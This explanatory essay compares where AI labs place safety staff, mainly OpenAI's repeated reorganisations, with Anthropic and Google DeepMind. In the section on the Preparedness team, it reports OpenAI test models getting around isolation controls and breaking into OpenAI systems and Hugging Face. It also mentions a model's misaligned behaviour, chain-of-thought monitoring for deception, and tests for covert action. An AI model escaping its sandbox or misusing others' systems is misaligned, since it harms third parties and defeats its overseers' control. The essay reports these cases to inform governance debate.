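# Should AI labs merge their safety teams with core research or keep them separate?

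## What does it mean to merge safety work with research, or keep it separate?

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ people to prevent their models from doing harm. Managers, staff and outside critics disagree about where in the company these people belong. One side wants them inside the research organisation that builds the models, where they can influence a model during its development. When OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive in July 2026, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Critics answer that safety staff in that position judge their own managers' work and, as the technology news site TNW argued in *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, have less leverage to delay or block a product.

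### Four kinds of safety work

The term "safety team" covers at least four jobs, and each relates differently to core research. Core research here means the teams that design and train a lab's main models, which the lab judges mainly by how capable those models are.

Alignment research tries to make models act as their developers and users intend. Much of it looks like any other research on models. For example, Tomek Korbak worked at OpenAI until it fired him in autumn 2026, and one of his tasks was to find out why the chain of thought of its newest models had become harder to monitor. A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and staff read it for signs of deception or rule-breaking. Korbak lists this task in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter he wrote with Wang and Balesni.

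Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause severe harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or making a weapon, or give someone serious help in doing so. An evaluator might place the model in an isolated simulation of a company network, instruct it to reach a protected file, and count how often it succeeds. The results can delay a product. In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached what it calls a critical threshold, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

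Safeguards, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits, reduce the harm from a model in use. Work on safeguards includes writing the rules for a training reward, which an automatic grader uses to score the model's answers, marking an answer down if it contains working malware, for example. A model still in the laboratory may not have these safeguards. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company deliberately omits or removes them while it trains and experiments. No court has yet tested that claim.

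Safety work also includes advising on a release and deciding whether it goes ahead. Someone assembles the test results, describes the safeguards and says whether they look sufficient. Then someone, possibly a different person, decides whether to launch. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, a lab's most capable ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

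The critics' worry applies most directly to evaluation and release advice, where one employee judges a product that other employees want to ship. An alignment researcher who finds a better training method makes no such judgement, though one who finds that the current method fails may be just as unwelcome. Labs group these jobs in different ways. According to TNW, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems until July 2026, was responsible for alignment, reward rules and evaluations. In December 2023, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, one OpenAI team dealt with misuse of existing models and another with future models far more capable than people. A report that a lab has "merged safety with research" may therefore concern one of the four jobs or all of them.

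### What separation consists of

Integrated safety staff work in the research organisation or report through it. A separate safety team does not report to the people whose work it judges, and those people do not set its budget or appraise its staff. Real arrangements often fall between the two, because a lab can separate its safety staff in one respect and merge them in another.

The most visible difference between merged and separate teams is whether safety staff and researchers share desk space, meetings and chat channels. People who share these may still have different bosses. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, agreed in November 2026 to have its researchers work at OpenAI and analyse models during training runs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They will work beside OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will pay them.

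The reporting line is the chain of managers who set a person's tasks, pay and promotion. In July 2026, WIRED reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's interim head of safety systems, reported to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. The newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* pointed out that Glaese in turn reported to Chen. A reporting line can also change without anyone changing desks. In the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), two former US officials said that the small government centre that tests AI models had been asked to report informally to a White House office, though it is nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department. Critics feared that the centre would mute its findings, while others expected it to gain prominence and perhaps money, which is much the same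 disagreement as the one in the labs.

Budget matters too, and in an AI lab budget largely means computing power. Safety experiments compete with training for the same scarce chips, so whoever allocates the chips decides which experiments happen. Even a team that reports directly to the chief executive may have to wait for chips. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, it pledged 20% of the company's computing power to the effort, according to TNW. A pledge like that, if management keeps it, gives some freedom to a team that reports to the head of research.

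What safety staff can find out depends on what they are allowed to see. A tester who can only send questions to a finished model may learn that it does something harmful. A tester who also has the training data, internal logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at earlier stages of training) might learn when and why the behaviour arose. Members of a research team usually pick up much of this information through their daily work, while people outside the team have to ask for it.

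Managers normally review the people who report to them, but a lab can split these roles so that a research lead sets an evaluator's daily tasks and someone outside research writes the annual review. The criteria matter as much as who writes the review, because a reviewer may credit an evaluator for problems found or for launches that went out on time. Evaluators may also own company stock whose value depends on the next launch, even if their manager is fully independent.

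An evaluator might be allowed to report concerns only to their immediate manager, or also to a committee, the board, or people outside the company. The limits on sharing with outsiders came into open dispute in autumn 2026, when OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI told reporters for The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. Korbak and colleagues dispute this in their letter, saying that they followed the norms of the time, and ask OpenAI to specify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The public record does not settle who is right about the dismissals, but either way, an employee's place on the organisation chart does not show whom they may warn.

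The last of these is stop authority, the recognised power to halt a training run, an internal use or a release. It differs from the power to advise against one, and outsiders often cannot tell who holds it. TNW observed that when OpenAI slowed its model in August 2026, it did not say who had made the decision. Formal rules do not settle this either. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If that is true, any stop authority granted by those policies may have had little effect in practice.

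### The basic arrangements

A lab can spread its safety staff through the research teams, so that each team has its own person for, say, biological or cyber risk. These people know the model well, and no single group has to track all the risks. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a lab has done this, as OpenAI's case shows. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had handed subjects such as biology and cyber to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded the team and that the leaders for cyber, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, by then its head of safety. Both accounts describe work divided by subject, but they differ on whether one team still exists above it.

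In another arrangement, a central safety team keeps its own name and leader, who reports to the head of research. OpenAI described such a structure in July 2026. Safety staff have colleagues who share their task, but disputes between them and the people training the model are settled by an executive responsible for both groups.

A safety team can instead report to the chief executive or the board, bypassing the head of research. The choice between the two matters because a chief executive is also responsible for revenue and launch dates. Board committees sometimes include management, too. In May 2024, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board. The Information pointed out that the committee consisted of the chief executive, Sam Altman, and three other directors, who together made up half of the eight-person board.

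Internal auditors check after the fact whether the lab followed its own procedures, such as whether the required tests took place before release and whether the results reached the people who were supposed to see them. They do not repeat the evaluations or decide whether to launch. Banks and other firms treat audit as the last of "three lines of defence", behind the staff who take risks and the staff who set limits on them, and auditors commonly report to a committee of the board.

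Finally, a lab can bring in embedded assessors, people from other organisations who get access inside the lab to check its safety claims. In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations for this role: Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would catch it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. According to ITPro, the materials assessors may receive include source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on the task. The lab doesn't control assessors' pay or promotion, but it does set the terms of their access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in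 Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

A lab can run several of these arrangements at once. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that OpenAI said in spring 2025 it had consolidated all safety governance under an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. In October 2026, Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to that group, the Safety and Security Committee and a Mission Advisory Council, as the bodies responsible for overseeing safety. The safety teams had reported through research since July.

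### A worrying result ten days before launch

An invented example, including its numbers, shows how these differences matter in practice. A lab plans to release a model in ten days. An evaluator has run the model twenty times in a simulated company network, and it took over the whole network nine times. The previous model did so twice. The lab's safety framework, a published policy that ties required protections to measured capabilities, requires extra safeguards for any model that can do this "reliably", but gives no number. Two of the nine successes also look as though the model exploited a flaw in the test.

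In the merged lab, the evaluator works under the head of research, who is also responsible for the launch date. Ten days before launch, she posts the result in a channel shared with the people who trained the model. They see it within the hour, and by evening one of them suspects a late round of training on coding tasks and starts working on a fix. The next morning she asks for chips to repair the test and repeat it. The head of research can immediately take them from another project, or tell her the repeat must wait until after the launch.

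If she gets the chips, she finishes the repeat six days before launch, with eight successes in twenty. Her manager then writes a summary for the launch meeting, and the head of research approves it. Either of them can call the result preliminary, argue that eight in twenty is not "reliably", or move it to an appendix. Both have seen false alarms before and want to ship, so they could do this without acting in bad faith. If they agree, nobody above them hears of the finding unless the evaluator bypasses the people who set her pay. Four days before launch, the head of research gives the chief executive a single presentation covering both the model's readiness and its risks, and the chief executive decides on that basis. Alternatively, the head of research, having heard the engineers' alarm on the first day, might already have delayed the launch by two weeks without waiting for any meeting.

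In the separate lab, the same evaluator belongs to a safety function whose head reports to the chief executive and may address the board. She tells the head of safety, who wants to look into the two odd runs before alarming anyone, so the engineers hear nothing for two days. The repeat test starts at once because the safety function has its own chips. But the evaluator has only the finished model. She needs logs and earlier checkpoints to learn why the success rate jumped, and the research teams are busy with the launch and slow to hand them over. Six days before launch, she has eight successes in twenty and no explanation, and the head of research says the test is unrealistic.

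Here the head of safety, but not the head of research, can keep the finding from the chief executive, and might do so for fear that fighting over an ambiguous result would hurt their credibility in the next, clearer case. The chief executive can keep it from the board, unless the head of safety uses their right to go to the board directly. Four days before launch, the chief executive hears two conflicting accounts. If the head of safety has the authority to stop the launch, it waits until they are satisfied or the chief executive or the board overrules them, and everyone involved knows who overruled whom. If the head of safety can only advise, the chief executive may listen carefully and still launch on schedule.

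Changing one detail can change the outcome in either lab. If the merged lab has a rule that every result above a set score goes to a board committee within a day, neither manager can hold the finding back, although both still control the evaluator's pay. If the separate function has no chips of its own, its repeat test has to wait on the head of research, just as in the merged lab. Internal auditors would probably reach the case months after the launch. An embedded assessor would hear of it in time only if the test fell within the agreed scope or somebody spoke up, and speaking up may not be private. Boise State Public Radio reported that, under the terms Apollo described in November 2026, if an OpenAI employee approaches the assessors without prior approval, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation.

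## What has happened to OpenAI's safety teams since 2023?

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff every year since 2023. It has dissolved three teams and disputes a newspaper report that it dissolved a fourth. In 2026 it moved responsibility for safety as a whole from the chief executive to the chief research officer.

| Date | What changed | Where the people or the work went |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved Superalignment | Other research teams |
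| October 2024 | OpenAI dissolved AGI Readiness | Other teams, with part of the work going to the chief economist |
| Spring 2025 | The head of preparedness stepped down | Safety governance went to an internal committee |
| February 2026 | OpenAI dissolved Mission Alignment | Seven employees joined other teams |
| March 2026 | Sam Altman gave up direct oversight of safety | Mark Chen, chief research officer |
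| July 2026 | Safety teams moved under Mia Glaese | Glaese, who reports to Chen |
| August 2026 | The Financial Times reported the end of Preparedness, and OpenAI denied it | Leaders for each subject, under Saachi Jain |

### Superalignment and its computing power

Dave Willner, who ran OpenAI's trust and safety division, stepped down in July 2023. The company looked for a successor, gave up, and replaced the division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a short news item based on reporting by The Information. Safety Systems would work on releasing models safely. Preparedness would assess the dangers of the company's large general-purpose models. Superalignment would look for ways to align smarter-than-human AI with what people want.

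Superalignment's leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. A senior research executive therefore co-led the team from the start, and it never reported to anyone outside research. It did have its own name, its own leaders and the promised 20% of the company's computing power.

OpenAI seems not to have kept that promise. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received the promised computing power. By then both leaders had left. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported Leike's resignation on 17 May in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

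OpenAI dissolved the team the same month, May 2024, and moved its remaining members into broader research efforts (Fortune, 2024). The company presented this as bringing the group closer to the rest of its research. The formal reporting line changed little because the team was already part of research. But its members no longer had a leader of Sutskever's or Leike's rank to ask for chips on their behalf, and the team to which OpenAI had promised the 20% no longer existed.

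That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit OpenAI in April, told Fortune that the company had gone from about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about 16. AGI means AI that could match people at most kinds of work. He didn't think the departures were coordinated, and described them as "people sort of individually giving up". Fortune also noted that OpenAI had made several commercial hires, including a chief financial officer and a chief product officer.

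Kokotajlo's count comes closer to measuring safety work than any list of dissolved teams does. But he gave it four months after leaving the company, when he was already a critic, and it covers only a few months of 2024. He also counted only people concerned with AGI, which probably leaves out many who built filters or tested current models. For most of the later changes, no comparable figure is public, only the names of teams and the people in charge. Those names don't show how many members left or whether the rest continued the same work.

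### AGI Readiness

AGI Readiness was mostly a policy research group that studied how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its staff to other teams. Brundage said that part of the work would move to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Fortune noted that month that he did not say where the rest of the staff would go.

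Brundage wrote in his farewell announcement that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this statement controversial, and that whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time was a separate question. Many readers still took the statement as an attack on OpenAI.

Brundage said he left partly because of constraints on what he could publish, a complaint that bears more directly on where a lab should place its safety staff. Fortune compared his case with that of Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until late 2023 and whom Altman had criticised for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly faulted the company. Brundage had his own team and a senior title, and Toner, as a director, had no manager, but both still faced pressure over what they wrote. A separate team therefore does not by itself free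 its members to tell outsiders what they have found.

A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage left soon after him. The researcher told colleagues in a message that, with Brundage gone and the team dissolved, it would be easier to work towards safe AGI from outside OpenAI. The researcher also thanked the company for supporting neglected subjects, including digital sentience (whether an AI system could have experiences).

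### Preparedness and Mission Alignment

Of the three teams from 2023, Safety Systems went the longest without dispute over its name or remit, though its leadership changed. Lilian Weng ran it until 2024, when she left to co-found a rival, Thinking Machines Lab. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021, succeeded her and stayed until July 2026.

Preparedness had less continuity. Its head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down abruptly in spring 2025, when OpenAI moved safety governance to its Safety Advisory Group. In February 2026 the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run preparedness. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* quotes a post in which Altman said the job was to "prepare for and mitigate" severe risks. According to TNW, Scandinaro held it for around five months. Turnover like this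 is a problem even if every successor is capable, because the head of such a team may have to tell executives that a finished model isn't fit to launch, and a recent hire has had little time to earn their trust.

Press accounts misdescribe Mission Alignment more often than any of the other teams. Altman announced it on 25 September 2024, with Joshua Achiam as its leader, on the same day that the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and two prominent researchers said they were leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the news of the team's end in February 2026, describes its purpose as promoting OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI transferred the team's seven employees to other teams, and Achiam became "chief futurist".

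TNW nevertheless calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, and Gizmodo wrote that it seemed to be. The shared word "alignment" probably explains the confusion. Superalignment was a technical research programme to which OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power, whereas Mission Alignment was a handful of people concerned with whether the company was keeping to its purpose. Achiam had a long record in safety research, so the two groups were not entirely different. But nothing in Platformer's description suggests that his team tested models or had a say in launches. When OpenAI closed it, staff who worried about the company's direction lost an advocate, but the checks on individual models probably didn't change.

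Outlets disagree about which safety teams OpenAI has disbanded, and therefore about how many. In July 2026, TNW listed Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. In August, it called Preparedness the third safety structure OpenAI had taken apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness, and left out Mission Alignment. Counting teams also gives the loss of Mission Alignment, which had seven people and a broad mission, the same weight as the loss of Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks.

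### From the chief executive to the head of research

In March 2026 Altman told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams. The Information's *Sam Altman told staff he has ceded oversight of OpenAI's safety* reports that he did so to concentrate on raising money, supply chains and building data centres. SiliconSnark's mocking *Sam Altman Delegated AI Safety to Go Build Datacenters* (2026) adds that safety went to Mark Chen and security to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Chen is the chief research officer, responsible for the teams that build the models. The article mistakenly calls him chief risk officer, which would make the move look like a transfer to an independent control function.

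The March change altered the reporting line more than the July merger did. Before March, the safety teams reported to Altman, who was above research and could in principle overrule it, and afterwards they reported to Chen, the head of research. Altman may not have provided much oversight in practice, given his many other responsibilities, and Chen may well have had more time for the work.

The July reorganisation put one more manager between Chen and the safety teams. *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026), published in WIRED on 10 July, describes the change based on a memo Chen sent to staff. Glaese, until then vice president of research and head of alignment, took over the safety teams and had safety added to her title. Heidecke had told colleagues that week that he was leaving, and Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, replaced him on an interim basis.

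Chen gave staff and the press different reasons for the merger. In the memo he wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, so the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told WIRED that the merger would give safety staff earlier influence. Both reasons can be true, but the merger's success would be measured differently under each. Better coordination would mean having tests and safeguards ready on time for a faster schedule, while earlier influence would mean safety staff changing what the company builds, which may sometimes slow that schedule down.

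That same week, OpenAI showed the speed that Chen had described by launching GPT-5.6, then its most capable model at carrying out programming tasks on its own. Zeff noted that OpenAI itself had reported worrying misaligned behaviour in the model compared with earlier ones. Safety staff had evidently found the problem, and the company published it but launched the model anyway. The launch came too early for the new structure to have affected it, so it isn't evidence against Glaese's appointment, but it also doesn't suggest that the previous structure had kept worrying models off the market.

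In Zeff's account of the memo, only the safety teams moved. Glaese took charge of them in addition to alignment, but Zeff does not report that the people who train OpenAI's main models were put under her. Chen oversaw both groups, as he apparently had since March. Other press accounts blurred which teams had merged. TNW wrote that the reorganisation brought the safety and research teams together "under a single leader", and Engadget wrote that an executive in charge of both would replace Heidecke.

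TNW also described the 2026 change as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. If the first was the end of Superalignment in May 2024, the gap was just over two years. That earlier change affected one team of alignment researchers, while the 2026 change reached the teams that tested models for dangerous capabilities and built safeguards, so critics had more to object to.

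Achiam announced his departure the same week as Heidecke's, after nine years at the company. Sandhini Agarwal, another former leader of safety teams, also left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year in the job, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Axios also cited a WIRED report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in a messy reorganisation.

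OpenAI was losing senior people of every kind that summer, so four such exits in two months don't necessarily amount to a protest or a purge. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left by mid-August 2026, including the heads of revenue and of applications, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. An unnamed source told Axios that people at the company saw the wider departures as an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders, but that explanation is convenient for an insider and nobody outside can check it. Zeff gives no reason for Heidecke's decision and reports only that it followed the reorganisation. Leike, Brundage and, later, David Robinson explained their resignations in public, and their statements are much better evidence about the company than the timing of anyone else's exit.

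### Does the Preparedness team still exist?

The Financial Times reported in mid-August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in late July. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its stock-market listing, while Altman was asking employees to drop "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT. Engadget reported staff cuts, but TNW, drawing on the same Financial Times report, wrote that nobody appeared to have lost their job.

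An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW on 18 August that the company had not disbanded the team. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carries the same statement, which OpenAI gave the outlet directly. TNW added the denial to the top of its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

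Both sides describe work divided by subject, which leaves it unclear whether anyone below Jain is still responsible for catastrophic risk as a whole. Scandinaro had that responsibility until July. He stayed at the company, but TNW reports that he moved to the implications of AI systems that improve themselves, one of the subjects whose leaders, according to OpenAI, report to Jain. The spokesperson named no successor. Jain may do the job herself alongside her other duties as head of safety, in which case the team could still exist as a name for the people under the subject leaders. A model that is fairly good at both biology and finding software flaws might pass each leader's test while being more dangerous than either result suggests. Someone has to look at both results together, and OpenAI did not say in its denial whose main job that is.

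TNW's article also makes the best case for the change. A central risk team can become a place where staff file warnings that nobody acts on, because the people who write the assessments are far from the people who work on the model. Specialists who sit with the engineers are harder to ignore. TNW observes that many security departments in other companies have made the same change and called it an improvement.

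Much of the alarm came from the timing. In July OpenAI was testing several models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. A few weeks later, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for foreseeing such events. The slowdown of OpenAI's next model followed in early August.

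The dates don't fit well with the idea that the reorganisation weakened safety and led to the attack. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11 to 13 July, so it began the day after WIRED described Chen's memo and more than two weeks before the reported end of Preparedness. The design of the tests and the faulty isolation dated from the earlier arrangement, when Heidecke was head of safety systems and Scandinaro was in charge of preparedness. The handover from Altman to Chen came about four months before the attack and might have mattered, but no published evidence connects the two.

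Accounts also differ on how long the incident lasted. TNW wrote that the breakout ran for months before anyone caught it. OpenAI places the incident in July, and the California Attorney General, who has every reason to make it sound bad, says the attack on Hugging Face lasted roughly two and a half days. He also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. By his account, the escape would have lasted longer than the attack, but still only weeks.

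The August slowdown is just as hard to use as evidence. TNW noted that it came after the team most associated with restraint had gone, but conceded that the order of events does not prove a connection. The slowdown does show that somebody at OpenAI was still measuring cyber capabilities and that executives acted on the result. But it came within weeks of an embarrassing and very public attack, when any company would have been careful. The new arrangement will be easier to judge if a worrying result emerges before a commercially important launch, without press attention.

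The Financial Times reported that the repeated reshuffles had frustrated employees, according to TNW, and some saw them as a sign of instability, according to ETV Bharat. This drawback of reorganising exists wherever the safety teams end up. For example, an evaluator who gets a third manager in six months has to explain the same unresolved problem to each one, and each has less background than the last.

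### Robinson's resignation and OpenAI's answer

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at the start of October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He had led the safety team's transparency work, including its launch reports. Jain ran Safety Systems as a whole, and Robinson's resignation did not change the safety organisation's leadership. But Robinson's job gave him a good view of launches, because the reports have to set out what the tests found and what the company did about it.

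Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he thought had become too dangerous as models grew more capable. He cited the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He praised his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. In his view, though, the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. As Constantin (2026) summarises in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, Robinson thinks AI companies should learn from nuclear power, where operators plan slowly and build in layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

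In response, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. The spokesperson added that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These statements described safeguards but did not address Robinson's main charge, which was about pace. On pace, OpenAI could point to its decision that same week to shelve the launch of its next model after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

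In the passages that Constantin quotes, Robinson blames the speed of launches and does not mention the July merger. Leike had made a similar complaint two years earlier, when Superalignment still had its own name and leaders. Both men thought the company put products first, although they worked under different structures. If they are right, moving the safety teams within the company would help only to the extent that it gave someone the power to slow a launch. Chen's memo can be read similarly, since he traced the problem to faster training and shorter release cycles, but he responded by reorganising the safety teams to keep up.

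In California's lawsuit of November 2026, the Attorney General also blames OpenAI's priorities, calling the attack on Hugging Face the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major lab had identified. He said OpenAI took misalignment seriously and had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand it since the incident.

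The structure seems to have stayed the same through the autumn. OpenAI last described it in its August statement, in which the leaders for each subject report to Jain. The company called her "our head of safety", without the "interim" that Chen had used in July, but did not say whether the appointment had become permanent.

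## How do other AI labs place their safety staff?

The press has followed OpenAI's safety teams more closely than those of any other lab. Outsiders know about the other labs' teams mostly from the teams' own blog posts, job adverts and occasional leaks. These sources show that a team exists and what it works on, but seldom who sets its budget, who appraises its staff or what happens when it objects to a launch.

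### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. Anthropic's research page lists alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work internally), societal impacts and a Frontier Red Team alongside groups for engineering, economics and science. A red team stress-tests a system to find out what could go wrong. The list does not present the safety teams as a control function separate from research.

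Anthropic's alignment researchers appear to report through research, an arrangement similar to OpenAI's. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI in May 2024, and TechCrunch, citing one unnamed person, wrote at the time that he would report to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. But that report is more than two years old, and it is unclear who leads alignment now. *Hai kỹ sư Google DeepMind nghỉ việc để cảnh báo AI*, a September 2026 article on the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, called Evan Hubinger the leader of alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger may have replaced Leike, or he may lead one part of a larger effort.

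Anthropic's Frontier Red Team reports to a different executive, Jack Clark, a co-founder who became head of public benefit. In March 2026 Anthropic combined three existing teams into the Anthropic Institute, which studies the risks of AI, and put Clark in charge. The red team is one of the three and studies cybersecurity risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). In one project it used Claude, Anthropic's model, to search the Firefox browser's code for vulnerabilities, then tested whether Claude could work out how to exploit them on its own. This is dangerous-capability evaluation, done under an executive whose title has nothing to do with training models. Clark is not neutral, because he co-founded the company, but he does seem to be free of a research head's conflict of interest.

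A risk institute can also be organizationally distant from the people who make launch decisions. It is unclear from outside whether the red team's results go straight to the people who approve a release or through research managers first. It is also unclear which team tests whether Claude could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

Anthropic divides its safeguards work between researchers and the staff who run the safeguards. In 2025 it announced a ten-person Safeguards Research Team, led by Mrinank Sharma, to study resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), automated red teaming, and ways of monitoring models for misuse and misalignment. A larger Safeguards organisation builds the infrastructure for deployment, puts the protections in place and maintains the rules for users. Anthropic promised that the two groups would work closely together.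 Sharma has since left the company, and Anthropic has published little about who oversees either group.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap groups the company's goals under security, safeguards, alignment and policy, but these categories do not show how its teams report. On the available evidence, alignment research at Anthropic is integrated with core research, at least some dangerous-capability evaluation is outside the research hierarchy, and the position of safeguards is unknown.

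### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has disclosed more about its alignment researchers than any other large lab has. Rohin Shah leads its AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which works on preventing existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. According to Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, the team has access to frontier models, information about how the lab made them, and substantial computing power. Such access is typical of integrated safety staff.

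They have also moved closer to the main models without any announced reorganisation. The team used to avoid work on the current priorities of Gemini, Google's main family of models, because that work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to the risks of future systems. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that they now think today's models may resemble the ones that will speed up AI research, so progress in aligning Gemini could carry over to those later models. A group called Deep Alignment therefore picks projects likely to generalise and works with the Gemini teams to get them into the finished product. Other members have helped build probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and have worked with Google's security teams to monitor the AI agents that Google uses internally.

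Farquhar and Shah write that their team's earlier focus on future systems probably made it late to useful work on present ones. According to Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed Shah in December 2025, Shah thinks it is harder to get safety work implemented among a frontier company's competing constraints than to decide what to do.

Shah's team, which does not describe itself as an internal opposition, sees its role mainly as producing evidence to settle factual disagreements and developing better techniques. It prefers this to advocacy, though its leaders concede that it would be bad if everyone took the same approach. If the team finds evidence that a model is unsafe, somebody else may have to argue for delay.

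Dangerous-capability evaluation at Google is harder to place because so many groups do it. When the lab published the first version of its safety framework in 2024, Shah's team did much of the related work. The framework has since grown to cover misalignment and harmful manipulation, and Shah and Farquhar report that the work is now done by "a huge number of teams across Google". For the risk report on Gemini 3 Pro, Shah's team supplied tests of whether a model can act stealthily and recognise its own situation, while partner teams had developed the methods for testing manipulation and cyberattacks. The people who build defences against severe risks work in another group, the Gemini Safety team, according to Google DeepMind's job advert *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations*.

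Google planned to move about 90 people who work on AI responsibility out of DeepMind in September 2026 and into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says these staff tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect people psychologically. The Journal broke the story after seeing an internal email and message-board discussions.

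Some of these employees, whom the Journal did not name, feared that the move would make them less independent and less able to spot threats. They expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to know what to ask. Several asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company replied that many teams across Google work on safety and that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on models and products.

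OpenAI's critics object to safety staff reporting to the head of research. The Google employees were moving out of the research hierarchy into a lobbying division, and they worried about their independence too. Their worry makes sense, because lobbyists may have just assured a government that the company's models are safe, which would give them their own reason to dislike an alarming result. Moving evaluators out of research makes them more independent only if their new managers have less of a stake in the findings. Here, the new boss might just have a different conflict of interest, and the evaluators might no longer have daily contact with the developers. But the employees had these fears before the move, and nobody has yet shown that it changed a test result.

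Google had made the opposite move two years earlier. According to its *Building for our AI future*, it transferred Responsible AI teams from its general research division to DeepMind in April 2024 "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It had also recently moved other responsibility teams into a central Trust and Safety group, to bring them closer to other responsibility staff. Some of the same people may have moved both times.

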